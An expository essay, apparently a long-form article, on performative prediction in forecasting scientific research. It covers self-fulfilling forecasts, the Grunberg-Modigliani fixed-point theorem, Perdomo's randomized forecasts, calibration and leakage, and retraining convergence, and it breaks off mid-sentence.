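# Performative prediction in science: forecasting research when the forecasts and AI tools change it

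## How forecasting tools can change the research they forecast

A research-forecasting tool predicts or recommends the topics, ideas, collaborations or experimental results of future research. The operators of a simple tool might publish a table every January that lists about two hundred topics in one scientific field and predicts each topic's share of the field's papers for the coming year. Doctoral students would read the table when choosing a thesis, and funders would read it when planning calls for proposals. In December the operators would count the papers and compare the actual shares with the predicted ones.

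When a forecast is published in January, the December count used to check it includes any effect the forecast had. Suppose one topic would have taken 5% of the field's papers if nobody had seen a forecast. The tool predicts 6%, a funder and a few dozen students move towards the topic, and it ends the year at 6%. The forecast looks exact, but it would have been a percentage point too high if it had been kept secret.

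A *performative prediction* changes the outcome it predicts once someone publishes it or acts on it. Perdomo and colleagues formalized the idea for machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In one of their examples, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In a 2023 survey, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would set off activity that invalidated it.

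### What people forecast about research, and for whom

The topic-share tool and its numbers are imaginary, but the tool has a close real counterpart. Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *PreScience*, built a benchmark (a standard test for comparing systems) from about 98,000 AI papers posted between October 2023 and September 2025. In one task, a system must predict how much the share of each of 202 topics changes from the first twelve months to the second. If topic z has share s₁(z) in the first year and s₂(z) in the second, the target is Δs(z) = s₂(z) − s₁(z). In other tasks, which concern single papers, the system ranks an author's likely collaborators, writes the title and abstract of a future paper from the earlier work it draws on, or predicts how many citations a paper will receive in its first year.

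Forecasts of research cover more than publication counts. Some systems predict the result of an experiment before anyone runs it, and other forecasts concern the pace of a whole field. For example, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites a question on the prediction market Manifold, where people began betting in May 2023 on whether an AI system would earn at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025.

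The users Ajith and colleagues have in mind are scientists looking for collaborators or promising directions, and policymakers who need to know which areas are gaining attention. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) counts commercial analytics platforms and public foresight programmes among the bodies that publish lists of emerging topics. Gracia has a financial interest in a firm that sells such lists. Unlike readers of a weather forecast, readers of a topic forecast can affect the outcome, because they write or fund the papers that the forecast is about.

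### Three routes from the forecast back to the research

The most familiar way a forecast changes research is that people see it and act on it. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, break this process into steps. Someone has to treat the forecast as credible, someone has to use it, and the system it describes has to be sensitive to that use. Even without evidence, a forecast can gain credibility from the forecaster's reputation, from the sight of others relying on it, or from a procedure that calls for a forecast, such as a funder's planning template with a column for expected growth.

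People who act on the forecast can change a topic's share in two different ways. A student who switches topics after reading the table changes the research itself. If an author instead adds a fashionable term to the abstract of a finished paper, the only change is the row in which the operators count that paper. King and Mertens make the same distinction in predictive policing, where software predicts crime hotspots and police send extra patrols to them. The patrols record more crime even if everyone in the area behaves as before.

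Forecasting tools can also change research when researchers use them to do it, even if nobody reads or believes a forecast. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model to forecast research ideas that are likely to appear after a cutoff date and to make them specific enough to test in the near term. The model must also give a rationale for each idea and explain how to implement or test it. An evaluator can score this output against later papers, but a researcher who needs a project can also use it as a plan.

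If the model behind the topic-share tool also serves as a brainstorming assistant in the field's laboratories, it may well suggest the directions it rates as likely, and those directions will gain papers whether or not anyone opens the January table. AI tools can also change the speed of research. An assistant that writes experimental code might let a group finish in two months what used to take six, and a forecast that leaves out the assistant would then underestimate the field's pace.

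In the third route, the forecast determines which outcomes anyone observes, and those outcomes become the training data for the next version of the tool. Suppose the operators pay experts to check topic labels but can afford to check only the forty topics with the highest predicted growth. A topic that the tool ranked low could double in size without the data recording it properly, and next year's model would be trained on data that show no growth. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a bank that approves loans based on a model's predictions and so has repayment records only for approved loans. A laboratory that tests only the ten compounds a model ranks highest, out of a hundred, has the same gap in its records. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels.

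A single decision based on a forecast can change research in several ways. A funder who pays only for highly ranked topics increases the number of papers on those topics and ensures that few results will ever come from the others.

### Private, public, self-fulfilling, self-defeating

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner credit the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani with distinguishing, in 1954, between private forecasts, which have no causal power over the outcome, and public forecasts, which may have some. The names are slightly misleading, because an unpublished forecast is private in this sense only if nobody acts on it. If a funder buys the topic table and uses it to set its budget without showing it to anyone, the forecast still affects which papers get written.

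Gracia's sealed bets come close to that. Each is a list of twenty biomedical topics that a detection program picked as likely to grow. Gracia computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, a short code that lets anyone check the list later without revealing it now, and timestamps the fingerprint through the Bitcoin blockchain. The topics stay secret until early 2029 or 2030, when publication counts will show which grew, so readers can't pursue a topic because it is on the list. The forecasts may still affect research slightly, because the firm sells lists from the same program, and a customer's list that shared topics with a sealed one could influence a few papers.

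A public forecast is self-fulfilling when publishing it moves the outcome towards the forecast, and self-defeating when publishing it moves the outcome away. The 6% forecast above was self-fulfilling, but it could have been self-defeating if students who saw it had expected a crowd and picked a quieter topic, leaving this one at 4%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give an everyday example of each. A platform that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. A traffic service that predicts a clear road sends drivers onto it, which makes it busier.

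A forecast can attract funders to a topic and also deter students from it, and only measurement will show which effect is larger. A forecast can also move the outcome in the predicted direction but too far, so that a prediction of 6% might lead to a result of 9%. There may or may not have been a number that would have stayed correct once published, which is called a fixed point.

### Scoring a forecast

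A single forecast is usually scored by its squared error, (p − y)², where p is the forecast, y is the outcome, and lower scores are better. The 6% forecast has an error of (0.06 − 0.05)² = 0.0001 if it stays in the locked drawer and zero if the operators publish it. For yes-or-no questions, p is a probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. The Brier score is the average of these squared errors over many such questions.

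A tool is calibrated if, across many forecasts, events to which it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. If 30% of topics grow in a typical year, a tool that gives every topic a 30% chance of growing is calibrated but doesn't help predict which ones will. Calibration is even weaker evidence of a good tool when forecasts affect outcomes, because the tool can become calibrated by changing the outcomes. King and Mertens similarly point out that self-fulfilling prophecies generate no error signal, so a mistake in the forecast, or in the way people use it, is easy to overlook.

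Waiting for outcomes takes months or years, so developers usually run a backtest instead. Paleka and colleagues describe the method as restricting a system to information from before some past date, asking it about events between that date and the present, and scoring the answers immediately. The topic-share tool, for example, could be given papers up to September 2024 and scored against the following year's papers. Students and funders could not have read these forecasts at the time, so the forecasts did not influence the outcomes. A backtest can therefore be a fair test of a forecast that is kept private, but its results may not hold once the tool is in use. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) explains that a newly deployed model can change the relationship between inputs and outcomes recorded in the historical data.

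### Drift, Goodhart's law and leakage

Research can change for reasons unrelated to forecasts, such as a new instrument, a new disease or a government budget cut. Machine-learning researchers call a change in the data over time *drift*. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish exogenous drift, which comes from outside the model (as when an ageing population changes a hospital's patients), from endogenous drift, which the model's own deployment causes. Performative prediction covers only endogenous drift. Both kinds look much the same in the data, and the standard response to either is to retrain the model on newer data.

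Suppose the January table predicts 6% for a topic. In March a company releases a free dataset that makes the topic cheaper to study, and the topic reaches 6%. The extra papers are ordinary drift if the company had planned the release years earlier, but they are a performative effect if its managers picked the topic because of the table, even though most of the papers' authors never saw a forecast. The two cases differ in what would have happened that year if the table had been withheld, which nobody observed.

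Even that comparison can miss a forecast's effect. If the managers acted on the table, but without it would have read a rival's report in February and released the same dataset, the topic would reach 6% either way. King and Mertens would still call the forecast self-fulfilling (an "operative" case, in their terms), because it did bring about the outcome. That seems right for assigning responsibility. For correcting a forecast for its own influence, the difference between the outcomes with and without the forecast matters more, and it is zero here.

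Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops measuring well once people make it a target. A university that pays bonuses for citations will get more citations, some of which don't reflect any influence. Goodhart's law overlaps with performative prediction, but each covers cases the other doesn't. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of drivers who follow the predicted fastest route, which can congest it even though none of them is trying to manipulate anything. The citation bonus, by contrast, corrupts a measure but involves no forecast.

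Researchers who add a fashionable term to their abstracts because the table predicted growth are probably examples of both performative prediction and Goodhart's law. The forecast is performative because it leads them to raise the topic's share. Goodhart's law applies because the share becomes a less reliable measure of the work people actually do. Students who really switch topics could raise the share by just as much without making it less reliable. Somebody has to read the papers to distinguish the two groups, because both raise the December count.

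Leakage is a testing fault in which information about the answers gets into a system's training data. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe how this happens with language models. Events after the supposed forecast date settle the outcome, and people also write articles and web pages about them. A model trained on those pages may recall the outcome instead of predicting it, even if the test question itself never appears in its training data. Here the outcome influences the forecast, which is the reverse of performative prediction.

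The boundary is harder to draw because published forecasts also enter training data. Paleka and colleagues warn that a language model may copy the human forecasts that evaluators later compare it with. If the operators publish their 6% in January 2025 and the field follows the forecast, a developer might later backtest a new language model as of February 2025. With the table in its training data, the model could repeat 6% and get a perfect score. This wouldn't be leakage, since anyone could have read the table by February, but the model would get credit for copying a forecast that helped bring about the outcome. If the backtest were dated December 2024 instead, the same table would count as leakage, and it would be unusually informative.

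Scores alone cannot distinguish these cases. A common check for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after the end of its training data. Zhang and Stadie object that a model also has legitimate, fresher information about the period around that date, so a model without leakage can show the same gap. A tool's readers can also affect its scores. If the topic-share tool does worse in the years after its release than it did in backtests, leakage may have raised its backtest scores, the field may have drifted, or students may have read the table and avoided the topics at the top.

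## Whether a published forecast can still come true

Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, made his case against economic forecasting in a 1928 book, which argued that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone. Some of his reasons concerned the data: a blog post on his case, *It Is “In Principle” Impossible to Use Economic Theory and Statistics* (2020), mentions small samples of cases that were too unlike one another. His most lasting reason would apply even with perfect data, because it concerns how people react to a forecast. Step by step, that argument runs like this:

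1. A forecaster with authority and reach publishes a forecast, and people whose actions affect the outcome believe it.
2. Those people act differently because of it.
3. Their actions change the outcome.
4. The changed outcome no longer matches the forecast.
5. The forecaster can't escape by allowing for the reaction in advance, because people will react to the adjusted forecast too, and to every later adjustment.

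*The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*, by the economist Ludwig von Mises, has an example of a forecast failing this way. If people hear in May that a boom will last until December, they will try to sell before December, and the boom will end early. Morgenstern illustrated the endless adjustment with Sherlock Holmes's flight from Moriarty. If Holmes takes the train to Dover, Moriarty will catch him there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty should expect that too, which makes Dover attractive again.

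Whether people believe the topic table and act on it is an empirical question. Even if they do, and the topic's share changes as a result, the forecast can still be right, because the reaction can move the share towards the published number. In the earlier example, it moved a topic from 5% to exactly the 6% that the operators had published. So Morgenstern needs the further claim that no forecast would still be right after everyone had reacted to it.

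### The 1954 theorem

In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) showed that, under fairly mild conditions, a published forecast of market prices can still come true even though people react to it. Herbert Simon showed the same in a separate paper that year for elections, where a published forecast can draw voters to the expected winner or rally them to the expected loser.

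Let p be the share the operators publish for a topic, and let R(p) be the share the topic then takes. R is the response function, and the forecast comes true if R(p) = p. The theorem is that if R is continuous on the interval from 0 to 1 and its values lie between 0 and 1, then at least one p satisfies R(p) = p. Continuity means that R has no jumps, so a small enough change in the published share makes only a small change in the outcome.

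To prove that a fixed point exists, define the gap g(p) = R(p) − p. At p = 0 the gap is R(0), which can't be negative. At p = 1 it is R(1) − 1, which can't be positive. If either gap is zero, that p is a fixed point. Otherwise, g is positive at 0 and negative at 1. Since g is continuous, the intermediate value theorem gives a p in between where g(p) = 0, so R(p) = p. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this by noting that nobody can draw a line from the left edge of a square to the right edge without touching the diagonal or lifting the pencil.

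The operators publish about two hundred shares at once, and a student's choice may depend on the whole table. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon used, also covers this case. If the outcomes all depend continuously on the whole table of forecasts, there is at least one table whose forecasts would all come true.

Simon's proof treats quantities as continuous, but a field publishes a whole number of papers, so a topic's share moves in small steps. I don't think this matters much for the topic table. If a field publishes 10,000 papers, and the real response is a smooth curve rounded to the nearest paper, then publishing the curve's fixed point gives an error of at most half a paper, or 0.005 percentage points. Large jumps do matter, and I discuss them below.

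### Readers who follow the forecast and readers who avoid crowds

For a large topic whose readers tend to follow the forecast, R(p) might be 0.10 + 0.5p. The forecast comes true when R(p) = p, which gives 0.5p = 0.10 and a fixed point of p = 0.20. If the operators publish 30%, the topic takes 25%. If they then publish 25%, it takes 22.5%, and if they publish 22.5%, it takes 21.25%. Each correction halves the distance to 20%.

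Now suppose readers avoid crowded topics, so that R(p) = 0.30 − 0.5p. The fixed point is 0.20 again, since 1.5p = 0.30. A forecast of 30% leads to a share of 15%, a forecast of 15% to 22.5%, and a forecast of 22.5% to 18.75%. Each correction overshoots 20%, but by less each time. A forecast that is too high pushes readers away from the topic, as Morgenstern expected, but a forecast of 20% still comes true.

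R gives the outcome for each number the operators might publish, but not the outcome if they publish nothing. Suppose the topic with followers would have taken 12% without any published forecast. If the operators publish 20%, the topic takes 20%, so the forecast comes true, but only because publishing it added eight percentage points. If they publish 12%, which would have been correct had they kept it private, the topic takes 16%.

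In both examples the corrections settle down, but that is not why a correct forecast exists. In a 1963 article, *Reflexive Predictions*, the philosopher Roger Buck argued that correct public prediction is possible if the sequence of adjusted forecasts converges, because the forecaster eventually catches up with people's reactions. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in 1965 that he had misunderstood their theorem.

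A forecast can come true even if repeated updating never reaches it, as a stronger reaction shows. Let R(p) = 0.50 − 1.5p, with any negative value replaced by zero. The fixed point is still 0.20. But if the operators start at 22% and keep publishing the last outcome as the next forecast, they get 17%, then 24.5%, then 13.25%, and eventually alternate between 0% and 50% forever. Operators who know R can instead solve R(p) = p and publish 20% straight away.

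Knowing R is difficult, however. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster has to know every equation in the model, including how far people will believe the forecast. For example, if half as many readers respond and the rule becomes R(p) = 0.10 + 0.25p, the fixed point falls from 20% to about 13.3%. If the operators overestimate their influence and publish 20%, the topic will take 15%. A correct forecast exists under both rules, but operators who don't know which rule applies may never find it.

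Palacio-Vera's own model relaxes this requirement by letting people revise their expectations after each forecast error. In the model, "trackers" do what they expect others to do, and "hermits" do the opposite. If a significant proportion of people are hermits, the group reaches a stable equilibrium, and a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe it. If everyone is a tracker, the main obstacle is credibility, because a forecast that everyone believes can come true even when no correct private forecast was available. So a topic that students avoid when it looks crowded may be easier to forecast in public than one they join when it looks crowded.

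Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied richer models of economies in which people trade under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

### Jumps and multiple fixed points

Jumps are easy to produce, because organizations like thresholds. Suppose one large funder runs a rescue programme for any topic with a forecast share below 20% and considers topics at or above 20% saturated. The topic takes 30% of papers with the programme and 10% without it:

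- R(p) = 0.30 if p is below 0.20
- R(p) = 0.10 if p is 0.20 or more

Morgenstern is right in this case because no fixed point exists. Every forecast below 20% leads to a share of 30%, and every forecast of 20% or more leads to 10%. If the operators publish a single number, they can do no better than an error of about ten percentage points, which they get by publishing 20% or just below it.

If fifty small funders used slightly different thresholds, their decisions would average out to a steep but almost continuous curve that crosses the diagonal near 20%. So I would worry about continuity mainly when a single body with a fixed rule dominates a field.

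A continuous R can also have several fixed points. Suppose newcomers ignore a topic unless they expect it to be fairly large, so its share is 5% for any forecast up to 10%. Between forecasts of 10% and 20%, each extra percentage point in the forecast adds two to the share. Above 20%, everyone who might join has already joined, and the share stays at 25%. Forecasts of 5%, 15% and 25% would all come true.

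The 15% forecast is fragile, because publishing 16% leads to 17% and publishing 14% leads to 13%. The other two are robust to small mistakes. All three have a squared error of zero, so the operators can't choose between them on accuracy. But the topic ends up five times as large if they publish 25% as it does if they publish 5%, so they are effectively deciding how big the topic should be, whether or not they see it that way.

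### The philosophers' debate

Social scientists were already interested in forecasts that cause their own success when Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon wrote. In 1948 the sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a belief that starts out false and becomes true because of the behaviour it provokes. The 20% forecast for a topic that would otherwise have taken 12% fits this definition. Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect".

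Philosophers of science then argued over whether such predictions separate the social sciences from the natural ones. Merton had claimed that they don't occur in the natural sciences. Adolf Grünbaum disagreed, and Buck objected to Grünbaum's criticism in a 1963 article. I find Grünbaum's side more persuasive. If a guidance computer predicts that a rocket will miss its target and corrects the course, the prediction defeats itself without anyone believing or deciding anything. It does so because it feeds back into the system, and whether a forecast of research does the same depends on its subject. A forecast of a compound's melting point won't change the melting point, though it may affect whether anyone measures it.

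The debate also raised a practical problem about testing theories. Palacio-Vera notes that a self-fulfilling forecast can confirm a false theory, and a self-defeating one can make a correct theory look false.

In *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, Kopec (2011) says that philosophers of science dropped the subject in the 1970s, after mostly concluding that the problems were minor or easy to avoid. He thinks they stopped too early because they understood the phenomenon too narrowly, and he reframes it in terms of probability. This seems right for research forecasts. If a topic has a 30% chance of doubling, a published table might raise that chance to 40%. If the topic then doubles, it may well have done so anyway, but the forecast still made doubling more likely.

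### Randomized forecasts

The 1954 theorem requires a continuous response and doesn't show the forecaster how to find the fixed point. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, removes both limitations by using a weaker standard of correctness. The forecaster may choose the published number at random, and the forecasts only have to be right on average over many cases.

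The funder's threshold shows how randomizing helps. Suppose the operators toss a coin and publish either 20% or a number just below it. The topic then takes 10% half the time and 30% the other half. The average outcome is 20% and the average forecast is just under 20%, but each forecast is still wrong by about ten points.

Perdomo's full guarantee is stricter than a match between two averages. Let x be the features of a case, such as a topic's past growth, and let y be its outcome. The forecaster picks a set C of tests. Each test c(x, p) gives a case a weight between −1 and 1, and the forecasts pass if

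|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε for every test c in C,

where E is the average over cases, taken with the outcomes that the forecasts themselves help to produce. If c always equals 1, this means that forecasts and outcomes match on average. If c equals 1 for chemistry topics and 0 for the rest, they have to match within chemistry. A test that gives weight only to forecasts near 70% comes close to ordinary calibration.

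To pass the tests, the forecaster uses *online calibration*, a method for making forecasts one at a time and learning each outcome before making the next. One of the algorithms that Perdomo uses, called K29, works as follows for a finite set of tests:

1. For each test, keep a running total A of the past errors y − p, each multiplied by the weight that the test gave it.
2. For the new case, compute S(p), the sum over all tests of c(x, p) × A, for the different values of p.
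3. If S(1) is zero or more, publish 1. Otherwise, if S(0) is zero or less, publish 0. Otherwise S is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so find a p in between where S(p) = 0 and publish that.

With this choice of p, the product (y − p)S(p) can't be positive, whatever the outcome. Adding the new error to the totals changes the sum of their squares by 2(y − p)S(p), which is at most zero, plus a term no larger than the number of tests |C|. After T forecasts the sum of squares is therefore at most T|C|, so no total can exceed √(T|C|). The average error on each test is its total divided by T, which is at most √(|C|/T) and shrinks towards zero as T grows.

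The third step uses the intermediate value theorem, as the 1954 proof did. But here S has to be continuous, and the forecaster ensures this by building it from tests that are continuous in p. The world's response can jump, and the forecaster never needs to know what it is. The drawback is that the tests can't separate forecasts that are almost equal. In the funder example, anyone who checked forecasts just below 20% separately from forecasts of exactly 20% would see that both were badly wrong.

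Finally, Perdomo turns the sequence into a single forecasting rule. After n rounds the forecaster has n past versions of the rule, and for each new case picks one of them at random and publishes its forecast. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of this combined rule on every test is at most

Regret(n)/n + 4√((log|C| + log(1/δ))/n).

Regret(n) is the largest value any running total can reach in n rounds, which is √(n|C|) for the algorithm above. Perdomo calls the procedure efficient because its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the best possible rate, and its computing time stays manageable.

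### Whether research forecasts meet the conditions

The theorem requires outcomes to fall within a known range. Shares and yes-or-no outcomes already do, but citation counts would need a cap. The theorem also assumes that forecasts affect outcomes but not features, that cases keep coming from the same source, and that each outcome depends only on that case's features and forecast.

The topic table violates most of these conditions. This year's table affects this year's paper counts, which are among next year's features. Fields also change for reasons unrelated to the forecasts. Topics compete for the same people, so a student who joins one topic because of its forecast leaves another, and each topic's share depends on the whole table. The bound on the running totals still holds, because its proof doesn't depend on where the cases and outcomes come from. But a good past record no longer guarantees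 a rule that will work on new cases.

Even the running totals need each outcome before the next forecast, but operators who publish two hundred forecasts in January see no outcomes until December. The bound also requires many rounds. If the operators forecast whether each topic will grow, use 20 tests, and want the combined rule's error to be at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, they need about 81,000 rounds, or roughly four hundred years at two hundred topics a year. With only one year's topics, the bound is slightly above 1, so it guarantees nothing. These are worst-case figures, and the actual errors could be much smaller, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee that.

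The theorem applies even less directly to forecasts of one-off events. The Manifold question about the International Mathematical Olympiad resolved only once. If a forecaster pooled it with hundreds of other questions and ran the algorithm on them in the order they resolved, the errors would balance out across the pool. But that wouldn't make the Olympiad forecast correct, or show how much the forecast had affected AI companies' efforts to win a medal.

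### Why calibration is not enough

Perdomo also argues that calibration is a poor goal when forecasts affect outcomes. In a simplified version of his example, people trust the tool so completely that a topic's probability of growing always equals the published forecast, or R(p) = p. Every forecast is then calibrated. If the operators give every topic a 50% chance, half of them grow, and if they give every topic a 90% chance, nine in ten grow.

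The squared errors are very different, though. The topic grows with probability p, giving an error of (1 − p)², and fails to grow with probability 1 − p, giving an error of p². The expected error is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). That is 0.25 at p = 0.5, its maximum, and zero at p = 1. Operators who published 50% could therefore have removed all the uncertainty by publishing 100% instead, but someone who saw only the 50% forecasts and their outcomes might conclude that topic growth was a coin toss and that nobody could forecast it better.

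In Perdomo's own version, if the published forecast is p, the event's probability is p + 0.01 when p is at most 0.5 and p − 0.01 when p is higher. No single forecast is calibrated, but a random mixture of 0.5 and a number just above it can pass every continuous test to any desired precision. The mixture's expected squared error is about 0.25, close to the worst possible, while publishing 0 or 1 gives 0.01. In performative prediction terms, the mixture is stable (retraining on the data it produces would leave it unchanged) but far from optimal.

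I think the example also counts against using squared error as the goal. When R(p) = p, publishing 0 scores as well as publishing 1, so the operators get the same score whether they make a topic grow or prevent it from growing. Perdomo notes that a forecaster can choose a loss function that also reflects which outcomes are desirable. One of his examples is −y, which is lowest when the event happens. Operators who minimized it would publish 1 for every topic, including those that didn't deserve more papers.

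## What happens when a model is retrained on data it has influenced

Operators of forecasting tools usually retrain their models and rarely solve for a fixed point or publish random forecasts. Every year they add the latest papers to the data, fit the model again and publish the new forecasts. If last year's forecasts changed which papers people wrote, the new model is trained partly on the old model's effects. Perdomo and colleagues built their 2020 framework to work out where repeated retraining leads.

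A model has parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. Deploying it leads to data with the distribution D(θ), where each data point z consists of a case's features x and its outcome y. The rule D is the distribution map. A loss function, such as squared error, scores the model on one data point, and Risk(θ, D) stands for the model's average loss on a distribution D. Ordinary machine learning treats D as fixed. Once D depends on the model, several things need separate names:

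- The *performative risk* of a model is PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)), its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces.
- A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk of all models.
- A *performatively stable* model has the lowest risk of all models on the data that it produced itself, D(θ).
- *Repeated risk minimization* is an idealized form of retraining. The operators deploy θₜ, observe D(θₜ), and choose as θₜ₊₁ the model with the lowest risk on D(θₜ).

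Retraining leaves a stable model unchanged, so a stable model is the equivalent of a fixed point for a single published number. A stable model may not be optimal, however. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner attribute this to a difference from the economics of the 1950s, which assumed that a perfect private forecast was possible. When the forecast exactly determines the outcome, as in the earlier R(p) examples, a fixed point has zero error, so no other forecast can do better. But a stable model still makes errors if outcomes remain uncertain, and another model might make smaller ones.

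### A forecast of whether projects succeed

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The same mathematics can describe a funder who forecasts whether research projects will succeed. Suppose half the projects have good pilot data (x = 1) and half don't (x = −1). The model's forecast is ½ + θx, so θ measures how far apart it puts the two groups. The actual probability of success is

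½ + μx + εθx.

Here μ measures the effect of pilot data alone, and ε measures the strength of the feedback. The feedback arises because the funder gives more money and attention to projects with high forecasts. Suppose both μ and ε are 0.2. Without forecasts, 70% of projects with pilot data succeed, compared with 30% of projects without them.

A model trained on data from before its deployment has θ = μ = 0.20 and forecasts 70% and 30%. When the funder acts on those forecasts, the success rates become 74% and 26%. Retraining on the new data gives θ = 0.24, and the next two rounds give 0.248 and 0.2496. Each round follows the rule θₜ₊₁ = μ + εθₜ, so the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. It forecasts 75% and 25%, which match the success rates that result when the funder acts on them.

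To find the optimal model, write out the expected squared error after deployment, which simplifies to

PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

This is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33.

| Model | θ | Forecasts (with / without pilot data) | Actual success rates | Performative risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Static (trained before deployment) | 0.20 | 70% / 30% | 74% / 26% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% / 25% | 75% / 25% | 0.1875 |
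| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% / 17% | 77% / 23% | 0.183 |

The optimal model is badly calibrated. Its exaggerated forecasts add about 0.004 to its squared error, but they also change how the funder allocates money, which makes the outcomes easier to predict and lowers the error by about 0.009. Half of all projects succeed under every model in the table, so the optimal model doesn't produce any extra successes. It lowers its error partly by reducing funding for projects without pilot data, and a funder might reasonably prefer the stable model, or one that scores worse than either.

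### When retraining settles down

In the coin example retraining converged quickly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it always converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if the loss and the distribution map are well enough behaved and

ε < γ/β.

After k rounds of retraining, the model's distance from the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times its starting distance. The three constants are as follows.

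- ε, the *sensitivity* of the distribution map, limits how much the data change when the model changes. The theorem measures the gap between two distributions by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other. The distance between D(θ) and D(φ) must be at most ε times the distance between the models θ and φ.
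- β, the *smoothness* of the loss, limits how fast the loss's gradient changes as a data point moves. (The gradient gives the direction and steepness in which the loss rises as the parameters change.) With a large β, a small change in the data can pull hard on the model.
- γ, the *strong convexity* of the loss, is its minimum curvature as a function of the parameters. With a large γ the loss has a sharply defined lowest point, and a given pull moves that point only a little.

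The proof compares the results of retraining after two models, θ and φ, are deployed. Let G(θ) be the model produced by retraining on the data D(θ).

1. On D(φ), the best model is G(φ), so the gradient of the average loss at G(φ) is zero.
2. On D(θ), the best model is G(θ). Since the curvature is at least γ, the gradient at G(φ) is at least γ times the distance between G(φ) and G(θ).
3. These two gradients belong to the same model and differ only because the data differ. The data are at most ε‖θ − φ‖ apart, and the gradient changes by at most β for each unit of distance, so the gradients differ by at most εβ‖θ − φ‖.
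4. Therefore γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ εβ‖θ − φ‖.

Dividing by γ shows that retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, Banach's fixed-point theorem implies that exactly one stable model exists and retraining converges to it. In the coin example, β and γ are both 2, so the factor is ε = 0.2, consistent with each round removing four-fifths of the remaining distance.

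The topic-share tool fits the same framework if the published share is the model's only parameter and the loss is squared error. β and γ are again both 2, so the theorem applies when the slope of R is smaller than 1 in size. This explains the two sequences of corrections in the previous section. Under R(p) = 0.10 + 0.5p, retraining from 0.10 gives 0.15, then 0.175, and continues towards 0.20. Under R(p) = 0.50 − 1.5p, the slope is too steep, and retraining ends up alternating between 0 and 0.50. Once it does, the forecast is wrong by fifty percentage points every year, even though the operators have perfect data.

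Smaller updates would fix this. If the operators published 0.10, saw an outcome of 0.35 and moved only 40% of the way towards it, they would reach 0.20 in one step and stay there. Perdomo and colleagues also study partial updates, under the name *repeated gradient descent*, but their guarantees still require a small ε and don't cover a slope of 1.5. Partial updates work here because readers avoid crowded topics, so a higher forecast lowers the share. If the slope were +1.5, with readers moving into topics with high forecasts, partial updates would also move away from the fixed point, though more slowly than full updates. The constant ε doesn't distinguish between these cases because it measures only the size of the reaction, not its direction.

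### Where retraining fails

Convergence can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. For example, a slope of exactly −1, as in R(p) = 0.40 − p, doesn't satisfy the limit on ε. A forecast of 30% leads to a share of 10%, and a forecast of 10% leads to a share of 30%, so retraining alternates between the two and never reaches 20%, which would have been correct.

Without strong convexity, retraining can fail to converge however weak the feedback is. Perdomo and colleagues show this with the loss βyθ, where θ lies between −1 and 1 and the outcome is y = εθ. If the deployed θ is positive, the outcomes are positive, and the model with the lowest loss on them is θ = −1. Deploying that model makes the outcomes negative, so the next model is θ = 1. Retraining keeps jumping between these two extremes, although θ = 0 would be stable. Strong convexity mostly makes training faster in ordinary machine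 learning, but under feedback it can determine whether retraining converges. Perdomo and colleagues also give an example in which retraining fails to converge because the loss is strongly convex but not smooth.

If the distribution map has a jump, no value of ε is large enough to satisfy the definition. The earlier example of a funder who rescued every topic forecast below 20% has such a jump, and a retrained tool's forecasts would alternate between 10% and 30% forever.

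Without jumps, a stable model usually exists even where retraining can't reach it. Perdomo and colleagues prove this for any finite ε if the loss is continuous and convex and the parameters stay within a closed, bounded range. But there may be several stable models, as for the earlier topic with fixed points at 5%, 15% and 25%. Retraining takes that topic down to 5% if the first table gives it 14%, and up to 25% if it gives 16%, and the tool finishes with a perfect score in both cases.

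### Echo chambers and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because no other model better predicts the data that a stable model produces. A model's operators can check whether it is stable by collecting current data, training the best model they can, and seeing whether it beats the deployed one. They can't check this way whether the model is optimal, because the current data don't show what would happen if they deployed something else.

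Splitting the performative risk into two parts makes this precise. Suppose φ is the deployed model and θ is a candidate to replace it. Then

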